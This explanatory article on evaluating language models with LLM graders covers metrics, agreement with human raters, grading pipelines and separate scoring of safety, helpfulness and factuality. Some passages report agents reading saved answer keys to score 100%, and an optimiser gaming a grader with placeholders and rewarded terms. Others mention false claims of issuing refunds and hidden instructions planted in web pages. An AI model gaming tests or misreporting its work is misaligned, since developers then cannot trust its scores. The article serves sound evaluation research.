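# Evaluating AI models with LLM graders calibrated against human raters

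## Graders, human raters and conventional metrics

Developers evaluate a language model by scoring its replies to prompts, which they can do in three ways. A conventional metric computes a score by a fixed rule, such as whether the reply exactly matches a stored answer. A human rater reads the reply and scores it by written instructions. A model-based grader, or grader, is a second language model that does the human rater's task. Research papers also call it an LLM judge, autograder or autorater. Many developers now use a grader to score every reply and check its scores against a smaller set of human ratings.

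### Conventional metrics

Exact match, the strictest metric, scores a reply 1 if it equals the reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from text summarisation, are more elaborate word-overlap metrics.

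The scores below compare three possible replies to the question "Why should you not mix bleach and ammonia?" with the reference answer "The mixture releases toxic gas." Every word is counted.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases a toxic gas. | Yes | 0 | 0.60 |
| Combining them produces poisonous fumes. | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| The mixture releases no toxic gas. | No | 0 | 0.91 |

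Exact match marks both correct replies as wrong. Word overlap does worse. It gives the highest score to a dangerous falsehood, because one "no" among six words hardly lowers the precision. More reference answers would help a little, but nobody can list every correct wording of an explanation.

Word-overlap metrics also penalize correct answers for being long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect false statements by language models, gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a correct twelve-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was only the year, so precision is 1/12 and F1 is about 0.15, below the 0.3 that the study, like earlier work, required for a correct answer. When the study applied that threshold to a version of ROUGE, Mistral-7B got 7.8% of a set of Google search questions right, while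 an LLM grader marked 39.0% of the same answers correct. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt raised the ROUGE figure to 20.9% and lowered the grader's to 35.8%, so the low ROUGE figure was partly due to long answers. Human raters who checked 200 of the answers mostly agreed with the grader, but the researchers had picked answers on which the grader and metric disagreed, so the sample cannot show how often either one errs on ordinary answers.

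Overlap metrics do much better when the answers are names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, overlap scores for whole systems correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness on the text questions. For lists of facts, *ListQA* (2026) found that a simple ROUGE threshold agreed with human raters on 89.3% of list items and a grader on 92.8%, a modest gain given that the grader costs more to run. String matching can still fail on short answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010", which are the same day but do not match as strings.

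Fixed rules remain the better choice when a program can check the result. Exact match is enough for a multiple-choice letter. In mathematics, software can test whether two expressions are equal. For code, a unit test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, regardless of how the code is written. Converting open questions to multiple choice allows exact match but changes what the test measures. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it picked the right option 83% of the time on one two-option test.

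Questions with no correct answer are at the other extreme. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five small models on 11,528 questions from a Reddit forum by comparing their answers with the replies people had posted there. The models scored between 21.1% and 22.6% on the simplest form of BLEU, while answers paired with the wrong question averaged 16.6%. The metric can therefore distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, but it is nearly useless for choosing among the models. Three graders also separated the models only weakly, perhaps because the models were about equally good.

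### Human raters

People see at once that "poisonous fumes" answers the bleach question. Developers treat human ratings as the standard for the other two methods. A response's human label is one person's rating of it, or the average or majority vote of several people's ratings.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Chandak and colleagues gave their raters the correct answer, but the raters still spent over a minute on each response because they looked things up. Raters also disagree with one another, and some questions, such as which of two travel articles is more engaging, have no correct answer.

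### Formats of model-based grading

A grader needs no special software, only a prompt. This one, written for illustration, asks for a factuality score on a reply that word overlap scored at zero:

> Grade the reply for factuality.
>
> Question: Why should you not mix bleach and ammonia?
>
> Reference answer: The mixture releases toxic gas.
>
> Reply to grade: Combining them produces poisonous fumes.
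>
> Score 1 if the reply makes the same claim as the reference, in any wording. Score 0 if it contradicts the claim or leaves it out. Give one sentence of reasoning, then the score.

A capable model would return something like "Poisonous fumes and toxic gas describe the same hazard, so the reply matches the reference. Score: 1." A script then extracts and stores the score.

Without a reference answer, this becomes single-answer grading, and the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues used such a prompt to obtain scores from 1 to 10. This method needs only one grader call per response, but it may miss small differences in quality, and the scores can shift when the developer changes the grader.

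In pairwise comparison, a person or model judges which of two replies is better, or whether they tie. People often find this easier than giving a number, and it works well when the differences are subtle. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 190 for twenty. The order of the replies can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the replies swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Pairwise verdicts can also conflict with scores. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that a grader may give one reply a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

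A reference answer helps most where the reply could mislead the grader. One test by Zheng and colleagues used a question about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, computed the correct total of $280 when asked directly, but as a grader it endorsed a reply of $295. On ten mathematics questions, each graded in both orders, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

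Chandak and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models and true reference answers. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a rule-based checker and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller, reached 0.97 with the reference. Matching a reply to a known answer is easier than judging whether the reply is true. But the method requires questions with one right answer. When the researchers converted two multiple-choice tests into open questions, they had to discard more than half of the questions because those questions didn't have a single right answer.

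Summaries, translations and advice have no single right answer, so developers grade them with a rubric, a set of written criteria that say what earns each score. A helpfulness rubric for the bleach question might award one point for naming the hazard, one for telling the reader to leave the room if the two have already been mixed, and one for plain language. The grader checks each item and adds up the points. A rubric is easy to combine with the other formats, and the prompt above contains a very short one. The scores depend partly on the judgment of whoever writes the criteria, so a bad reply can earn full marks if the rubric is poor.

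### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Much of the early confidence in LLM graders came from a study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In one, the model had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

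On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85% of comparisons, and two human raters agreed with each other in 81%. These figures, which exclude ties, are the source of the often repeated claim that LLM graders agree with people over 80% of the time. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, compared with 33% for random votes.

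GPT-4's small lead over the human raters does not make it the better judge, because tending to side with the majority raises any grader's rate of agreement with people, as explained in the study. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees (33%), but a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%).

The 80% agreement also depended on which models were compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and the raters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the models tested, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, formed many unequal pairs. Successive versions of a model are usually closely matched, so a developer comparing them can expect agreement nearer 70%. The study also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall preference and, as noted in the paper, largely neglected safety.

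A grader's MT-Bench score is a poor guide to how it will do on work with right and wrong answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 graders, including leading models of early 2026, on the old MT-Bench votes. With ties excluded, all of them agreed with the human raters between 79% and 85% of the time, despite three years of progress. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct verdict, the same graders ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, slightly beat GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench (84.1% against 83.6%) but scored well below it on JudgeBench (66% against 81%).

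Stronger models don't reach human level on every task either. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on rating code summaries, code readability, and the notes that programmers attach to their changes. Over each full set of items, all three models were further from the median human rating than a single human rater was from the median of the others. They also did not consistently outperform the older graders, including GPT-4, from the original studies. Developers therefore have to measure agreement separately for each task and each grader.

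### Two kinds of error and the margin around an estimate

A grader can have high overall agreement with human labels and still be useless for its purpose. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader classified 105 responses as faithful or inaccurate and matched the researchers' labels on 102. It had marked every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones.

The problem becomes visible when two rates are measured separately. A response is positive if it truly meets the standard and negative if it does not. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of negatives that it fails. The table applies both to this case and adds two terms for the uncertainty from labelling only a sample. Its last two rows assume that human raters label 300 randomly chosen responses and pass 70% of them.

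| Term | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of truly good responses that the grader passes | 102 of 102, or 100% |
| Specificity | Share of truly bad responses that the grader fails | 0 of 3, or 0% |
| Variance | How widely an estimate would scatter if one drew the sample again and again (the average squared distance from its mean) | 0.7 × 0.3 / 300 = 0.0007 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples | about 65% to 75% |

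The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.026 here, and the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a grader to compare research reports written by AI systems, and checked it against 50 expert judgments on ten pairs of reports. The grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only 50 judgments, the 95% interval around the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%, so the data don't show whether the grader agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other.

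### The running example: assistants A and B

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two assistants, A and B, gives acceptable answers more often, and by how much. Both have answered the same 10,000 prompts. A grader has scored all 20,000 responses as pass or fail, and the budget allows a few hundred human labels.

The grader passes 82% of A's responses and 78% of B's. With so many responses, the sampling error is small, and the 95% interval for A's 4-point lead is roughly 3 to 5 points. This interval estimates the lead A would have if the same grader graded more responses of the same kind, so it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes.

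Those mistakes could account for the entire lead. Suppose 75% of each assistant's responses are truly acceptable, and the grader's sensitivity is 95% for both. Its specificity is 57% on A and 73% on B, perhaps because A's bad responses sound more convincing. For A, the grader then passes 95% of the good responses and 43% of the bad ones, so the overall pass rate is 0.95 × 75 + 0.43 × 25 = 82%. For B, it is 0.95 × 75 + 0.27 × 25 = 78%, so A leads by 4 points even though the assistants are equally good.

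The developer also could not reliably detect a 4-point lead using 300 human labels without the grader. With 150 labels for each assistant, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 10 points in each direction.

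## Combining conventional metrics with model-based graders

Most developers use fixed rules for whatever a program can check, model-based graders for what needs interpretation, and human raters for disputed cases and those where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends much the same division, with human raters used sparingly to validate the other two methods.

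The share of decisions made by code or fixed rules, rather than by a grader, varies widely. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that operate computers, code decides 1,147 of the 3,284 scored checks and a grader decides the other 2,137. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) compared two systems on 200 questions each. Rules decided only 8 of the 400 answers, six because they were empty and two because they cited nothing, and GPT-5.5 graded the other 392.

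Even when a question has an exact answer, a poor grading rule can mark correct responses wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One reason was a rule that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

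Checking some requirements takes both a script and a grader. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of whether coding agents follow instructions, includes checks in which a script first narrows the candidates and a grader then judges the ambiguous ones. For instance, if the instruction is to explain every public function in a comment, a script can find the functions and their comments, and a grader can judge whether each comment explains its function.

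### One reply through the pipeline

Suppose a customer bought three lamps at $24 each, sent back two that arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop's assistant can issue refunds and must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with an amount and a message. It gives the amount as 48.00 and writes: "I'm sorry two of your lamps arrived broken. I've refunded $48 to your card, and you'll have it within two days."

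1. A script parses the reply and finds both fields. Had one been missing, grading would have stopped here, before the developer paid for a grader call.
2. A second script multiplies the returned items by the price in the order record. It gets $48, so the amount is right.
3. A third script finds the refund in the shop's database. The message alone couldn't show this, since an assistant can announce a refund it never issued.
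4. A grader receives the message, the shop's policy and three questions. Does the message acknowledge the problem, does it explain what happens next, and does it agree with the policy? The policy says refunds take "two to seven days". The developer runs the grader three times. All three runs pass the first two questions, but on the third, two runs fail the message and one passes it.
5. Because the runs disagree, the pipeline sends the reply to a human rater, who fails it on the third question because the customer would read "within two days" as a promise. The pipeline also sends every refund above $500 to a human, even when the grader's runs agree.
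6. The pipeline stores every result, including the grader's three verdicts and the human's decision.

Some pipelines settle disputes between graders without human review. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models grade each case independently, and any disagreement goes to a fourth, GPT-6 Astra. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which classifies the mistakes agents make with tools, takes a majority vote of two graders and a fixed rule. If all three choose different categories, the rule's category is used. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a grader's confidence, rather than disagreement between graders, to choose which grader to trust on each case. This method provides a statistical guarantee on agreement with humans and often avoids the cost of the strongest model.

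If humans review only the cases on which the graders disagree, they will miss cases on which all the graders make the same mistake. A developer can only find such errors by also sending humans some cases on which the graders agreed.

### Gates, weighted scores and separate reporting

The developer still has to turn the stored results into a comparison of models. A gate ends grading when a check fails, so the reply gets no credit for anything else. A weighted score is the sum of the results, each multiplied by a weight, so a strong result can make up for a weak one. With separate reporting, the developer publishes each result and lets readers decide how much each one matters.

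Suppose two more assistants, C and D, each answer 1,000 refund requests. C writes better messages, but D gets the refund amount right more often. For both assistants, the quality of a message doesn't depend on whether the amount is right.

| Measure (out of 100) | C | D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts, checked by rule | 60 | 90 | D |
| Message quality, scored by grader | 90 | 70 | C |
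| Gate: a wrong amount scores 0 | 54 | 63 | D |
| Weighted: amount 30%, message 70% | 81 | 76 | C |
| Weighted: amount 50%, message 50% | 75 | 80 | D |

D wins with the gate and C wins with the first set of weights, even though the replies are the same. Changing only the weights can also reverse the ranking, because D leads whenever the amount counts for more than 40%. Separate reporting gives only the first two rows and no overall winner.

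A gate makes sense when one failure makes the rest worthless. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates advice from language models in industry, gives no overall score to advice that fails a hard gate. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends gates because an average can hide a factual error behind a high score for completeness. But gates discard information. As Anthropic points out, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and partial credit records that difference.

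Mistakes in the rules also affect a gated score more than a weighted one. If a faulty script rejected one in ten of D's correct amounts, D's gated score would fall from 63 to 57, while its score with the 30/70 weights would fall only from 76 to 73. A rule that often rejects valid answers should therefore not be a gate.

The difficulty with weighted scores is justifying the weights. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised phone assistants, scores some tasks as λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × grader score, where λ is between 0 and 1. The grader counts for more in tasks that depend more on the user's preferences. *AutoMetrics* (2025) instead uses regression to find the weights that best predict human ratings. This bases the weights on evidence rather than a guess, but they then depend on which people rated which responses.

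Reporting results separately lets readers apply their own weights. *CLASHarness* reports pass rates for coded and graded checks side by side. *Harness-IF* labels each instruction as something the agent must, should or may do. It stores scores that weight these 3, 2 and 1, but its published rates count all instructions equally. Developers also have to choose weights when they combine dimensions such as safety and helpfulness.

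### RAND's test of five grader designs

The grader can also be simple or elaborate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grader designs.

- Single rubric puts the task, the scoring scale and the response into one prompt and asks for one score.
- Metaprompting first has a model rewrite the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a persona for the grader.
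- List of items makes a separate call for each element the answer should contain, scores it 0 or 1, and adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, with weights fitted to artificial examples.
- Prompt optimisation uses a software library called DSPy to search for the prompt with the smallest error on artificial examples.

They tested these designs on four benchmarks that people had already scored: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). Each benchmark used only four of the designs. The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. The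 table shows the published errors averaged over the five graders.

| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

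The single rubric had the smallest average error on three of the four benchmarks. On the biology answers, the list of items did better, but only for the weaker graders. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. This benchmark has only 48 answers, so most of the differences on it are within the margin of error.

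The elaborate designs probably did worse because of their artificial examples, which one model wrote and another checked. Criteria decomposition with GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on the artificial essays and 14.2% on the real ones. Some of the worst results look more like broken prompts than bad designs. On the DNA orders, four different models using optimised prompts had exactly the same error, 18.8%, which suggests that they gave the same scores regardless of what the agent had done. The results are therefore stronger evidence that optimised prompts need testing on real human scores than that optimisation can't work.

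The report's headline claim is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to "baseline autograders". Those baselines also used a single rubric, but on weaker models, so the figure measures the benefit of a better model, not of the single-rubric design.

Dev and colleagues also had three people without relevant expertise grade 47 of the essays and three others grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric came closer to the expert scores than these non-experts did, by 3 points on the essays and by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points on biology. Grading the 47 essays took one person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19. The study tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and its model graders are now old, so newer ones may handle complex instructions better.

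*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat newer models and also found little benefit from elaborate designs. The researchers collected 931 records of agents carrying out tasks on Android phones and had people label each as a success or failure. They then compared five existing grading methods with a plain prompt containing up to 48 screenshots. The plain prompt was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it was right 90.8% of the time and used 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per record, while the best of the other methods reached 90.6% with 21,900.

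### Deterministic checks around a grader

A grader's mistakes do more damage when a system optimises against its scores. In a self-improving agent, one model rewrites the agent's instructions, and the system reruns the tests and keeps the new version if it scores higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality, and argues that a grader should never make the final decision.

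One early optimisation loop was meant to bring a code-quality grader closer to human scores on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the grader's rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced text that the software couldn't parse, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the typical human score than the original grader's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder. In another case, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases after finding saved answer keys on the computer, but 68.1% without access to those files.

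Wahi's remedy is a series of checks, run from cheapest to most expensive. Code first rejects any change that adds too many edits or examples, tells the agent to read files, or breaks the output format. A second model then judges whether the change is sensible, but it can't overrule a rejection by the code. Finally, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change if the score drops. In one run, all the discussion among the models used about 15,000 tokens and the tests about 45 million, so running the tests last saves money. The test sets also include canaries, cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

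Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the code and the second model had both accepted but that lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports rerunning the tests after each change, but the total overstates what the gates achieved. It includes the placeholder incident, which a human auditor caught after the automatic gate let it through. It also includes two changes rejected for having too many examples because the code enforced a stricter limit than the optimiser had been given. And the final gate isn't fully independent of graders, because a grader decides whether each case passes on the free-form contract tests.

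Wahi also reworded the code-quality grader's rubric over four rounds, without improving the grader. Wahi then had the grader write its reasoning before its score, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is five more repositories out of 54, but only three more than with the original rubric. For 39 of the 54, the reference score came from a model tuned to match human experts, so most of this result measures agreement between models. All the models belonged to one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result came from a single run. Wahi discloses these limits. The study is good evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much of the improvement from the gates would carry over to other settings.

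### Graders that gather evidence

An ordinary grader receives only what the developer puts in the prompt, so it can't open a file the agent claims to have saved or look up a recent event. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes graders that run checks before giving a verdict, often with tools such as web search and code execution. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks. Others search only when the evidence seems insufficient, or use each result to decide what to check next.

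*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares two responses. A model first decides whether any tool would help. For long factual text, the system splits each response into separate claims, rewrites each claim so it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. A model then reads the findings and picks the better response. If no tool fits, the system uses an ordinary grader.

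One test used pairs of texts, one of which contained planted factual errors. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o picked the right text 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A more detailed prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them, so a better prompt alone gave most of the improvement seen with the tools. In mathematics and coding, the tools helped in some cases but not others.

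Tools should help graders more when the evidence is outside the response. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests this with 155 tasks in web search, data systems and graphical interfaces. Graders that could interact with the environment consistently beat ordinary ones. You and colleagues found no general advantage from tools on fixed pairs of responses. The best tool-using grader scored 83.7% on one benchmark, against 73.9% for the best ordinary model in the comparison, but on JudgeBench it scored 66.7% against 67.7%. Most of these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the benchmarks rarely require outside evidence.

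A grader that uses tools can take much longer than an ordinary grader but cost only slightly more. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an early test on software projects, the tool-using grader took 118 minutes and cost $30.58, while an ordinary grader took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. Three human evaluators needed 86.5 hours, worth about $1,300.

Each extra step can also introduce an error. The grader may check the wrong claim, rely on a poor source or misread a result, and its verdict then looks better supported than it is. In Findeis and colleagues' system, a model still decides whether the search results support a claim. A web page can contain hidden instructions to the grader, and a grader with access to a live system can change what it is supposed to inspect. Tool use is worth the risk when nobody can write the check in advance, but for the lamp refund, a script that reads the database is cheaper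 and safer than a grader that explores it.

### Does automation favour what is easy to score?

All these methods make automatic scoring cheaper, so developers may be tempted to test only what a machine can score. In 2025, Anthropic encouraged this in its documentation, advising customers to structure test questions for automated grading, prefer many questions with a slightly weaker signal over fewer hand-graded ones, and avoid human grading if possible. In a newer guide, Anthropic gives people a larger role, including regularly calibrating graders against experts on subjective work.

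Simple tests can miss what users value. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests used one-shot coding problems, which didn't capture the model's improvement on longer, more complex tasks. The company saw the improvement only after it built new tests.

Graders also make it possible to test things that fixed rules cannot. Wang and colleagues explain that rule-based checks on phone tasks require separate programming for each task, so benchmark developers turned to graders to cover more apps. *KnowU-Bench* grades communication style and how well an assistant balances a user's competing preferences.

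But a grader still scores only what its rubric mentions and its input contains. Wahi's optimiser learned to fill its explanations with terms the grader rewarded, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects. These cases show that the worry is reasonable, but not how often automation changes what developers choose to test. Measuring that would require comparing the tests that similar teams write with and without automatic grading. A simpler check for a single developer is to have people read a random sample of responses without the rubric and write down every problem they notice, then count how many of those problems the pipeline cannot score.

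## Scoring safety, helpfulness and factuality separately

Each dimension needs a definition that a grader can apply without considering the others. The table gives working definitions of safety, helpfulness and factuality, along with two measures that are easy to confuse with them.

| Measure | Question for the grader | What the grader needs | Sample rubric line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Does the reply breach a written policy? | The policy, the whole conversation and the reply | Fail the reply if it contains anything the policy forbids. Quote the passage and the rule. |
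| Needless refusal | Did the assistant decline something the policy allows? | The same | Mark "yes" if no rule forbids the request and the reply withholds all or part of the answer. |
| Helpfulness | Would the reply meet the user's need if everything in it were true? | The conversation and any known facts about the user | Pass the reply if the user could take the next step without asking again. |
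| Factuality | Are the reply's claims true? | A correct reference answer or other reliable evidence | Fail the reply if the evidence contradicts any claim. List those claims. |
| Support | Do the claims follow from a supplied document? | The document | Fail the reply if any claim does not follow from the document. |

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners produce the most poisonous gas and how to fill a neighbour's flat with it. A reply with accurate instructions passes on factuality, passes on helpfulness because it gives the user what they wanted, and fails only on safety. If the grader gave one overall score, it would have to weigh the harm against the usefulness, and the developer couldn't tell from the score how it had done so.

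### Safety and needless refusal

Without the developer's policy, a grader can apply only its own standard of what is dangerous. A bank may forbid its assistant to recommend particular shares, and no grader could infer that rule from a polite, accurate recommendation. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard grader prompts have no place for the developer's policy or standing instructions. Of the four kinds of information they tested adding to a grader's prompt, the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer.

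An assistant can avoid every breach by refusing every request, so developers need to count needless refusals separately from breaches. Suppose assistants E and F each receive 1,000 requests, and the policy forbids answering 100 of them.

| Result | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests answered | 2 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Allowed requests refused | 90 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| All requests handled correctly | 90.8% | 92.0% |

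Model F has the better combined figure even though it breaches the policy 15 times as often. Allowed requests outnumber forbidden ones nine to one, so the combined figure mostly measures how often a model refuses allowed requests.

### Helpfulness

A user's need can differ from the literal request. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical replies, includes a user who demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to give any details. A confident diagnosis would satisfy the request, but the user needs to hear that nobody can give one on so little information. The rubric awards 5 points for expressing uncertainty and another 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice.

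In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used this case to test their own company's medical assistant. The assistant declined to diagnose, listed some possible causes and suggested seeing a professional. It received the second 5 points for recommending professional help, and the published explanation doesn't mention whether it had answered the question. Each rubric line should contain only one requirement, because a grader can pass a reply that meets only half of a combined one.

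The definition of helpfulness includes the words "if everything in it were true" so that a false claim doesn't lower both the helpfulness and factuality scores. But a fluent, well-organised falsehood can then score highly on helpfulness, so the helpfulness score means little without the factuality score.

### Truth and support

Before writing a factuality rubric, the developer has to decide whether to measure if an answer is supported by its source or if it is true. Suppose a museum's assistant answers from a leaflet that misprints the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge as 1973. The leaflet supports the answer "It opened in 1973", but the correct year is 1937, which the leaflet doesn't support. A tool that summarises contracts should follow its document even where the terms are surprising, while a general assistant should get the year right.

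A grader can't judge whether documents support a reply unless it sees them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages didn't include a cost. A grader that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the same grader found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

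They found the same effect on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or not. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three graders whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

The grader doesn't need the whole source. Given only the most relevant 11% of the text, it still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical threshold, though 50 went in the predicted direction, so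 these findings rest on the measurements rather than on the theory behind the predictions.

A grader without the right material also makes answers worse when a system revises them based on its feedback. In one experiment, a model revised its answers using feedback from a grader that hadn't been given the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without feedback, the share instead rose to 87%.

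### Checking a reply claim by claim

A long reply can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole reply gives the developer little information. Many graders check the statements one at a time. For example, a reply about Marie Curie might say, "She was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the prize in Chemistry in 1911, both shared with her husband." Only the claim that she shared the 1911 prize is false.

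As in Findeis and colleagues' web-search system, a model splits the reply into single factual claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". It leaves out opinions and advice. The grader then compares each claim with evidence from a search or a reference text and marks it true, false or unverified.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | True |
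| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | True |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | True |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with her husband. | True |
| Marie Curie shared the 1911 prize with her husband. | False |

The reply scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the model had kept "she shared both prizes with her husband" as one claim, the same reply would have scored 3 out of 4, or 75%. Adding five more true facts about Curie would raise the score from 80% to 90% without correcting the error, so developers should report the number of false claims as well as the percentage.

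Checking a reply claim by claim can miss a misleading overall impression. A reply may truthfully state that 90% of patients recovered on a drug but omit that 90% also recovered on a placebo. Every claim passes, but the reader is misled about how well the drug works. A rubric for claim-by-claim checking therefore also needs an item on whether the reply as a whole is misleading.

Checking claims against a document doesn't always require a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small model that judges only whether one statement follows from another, along with software that links each claim to sentences in the source. Together they found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a large language model given the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But they did little better than chance on summaries (a balanced accuracy of 0.522), because summaries reword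 their sources.

### Graders without a correct reference

Facts about the world are harder to check because the grader may not have a document containing the answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied graders that have to rely on their own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. Six language models answered these and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three human raters marked each of the 1,200 responses as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as graders.

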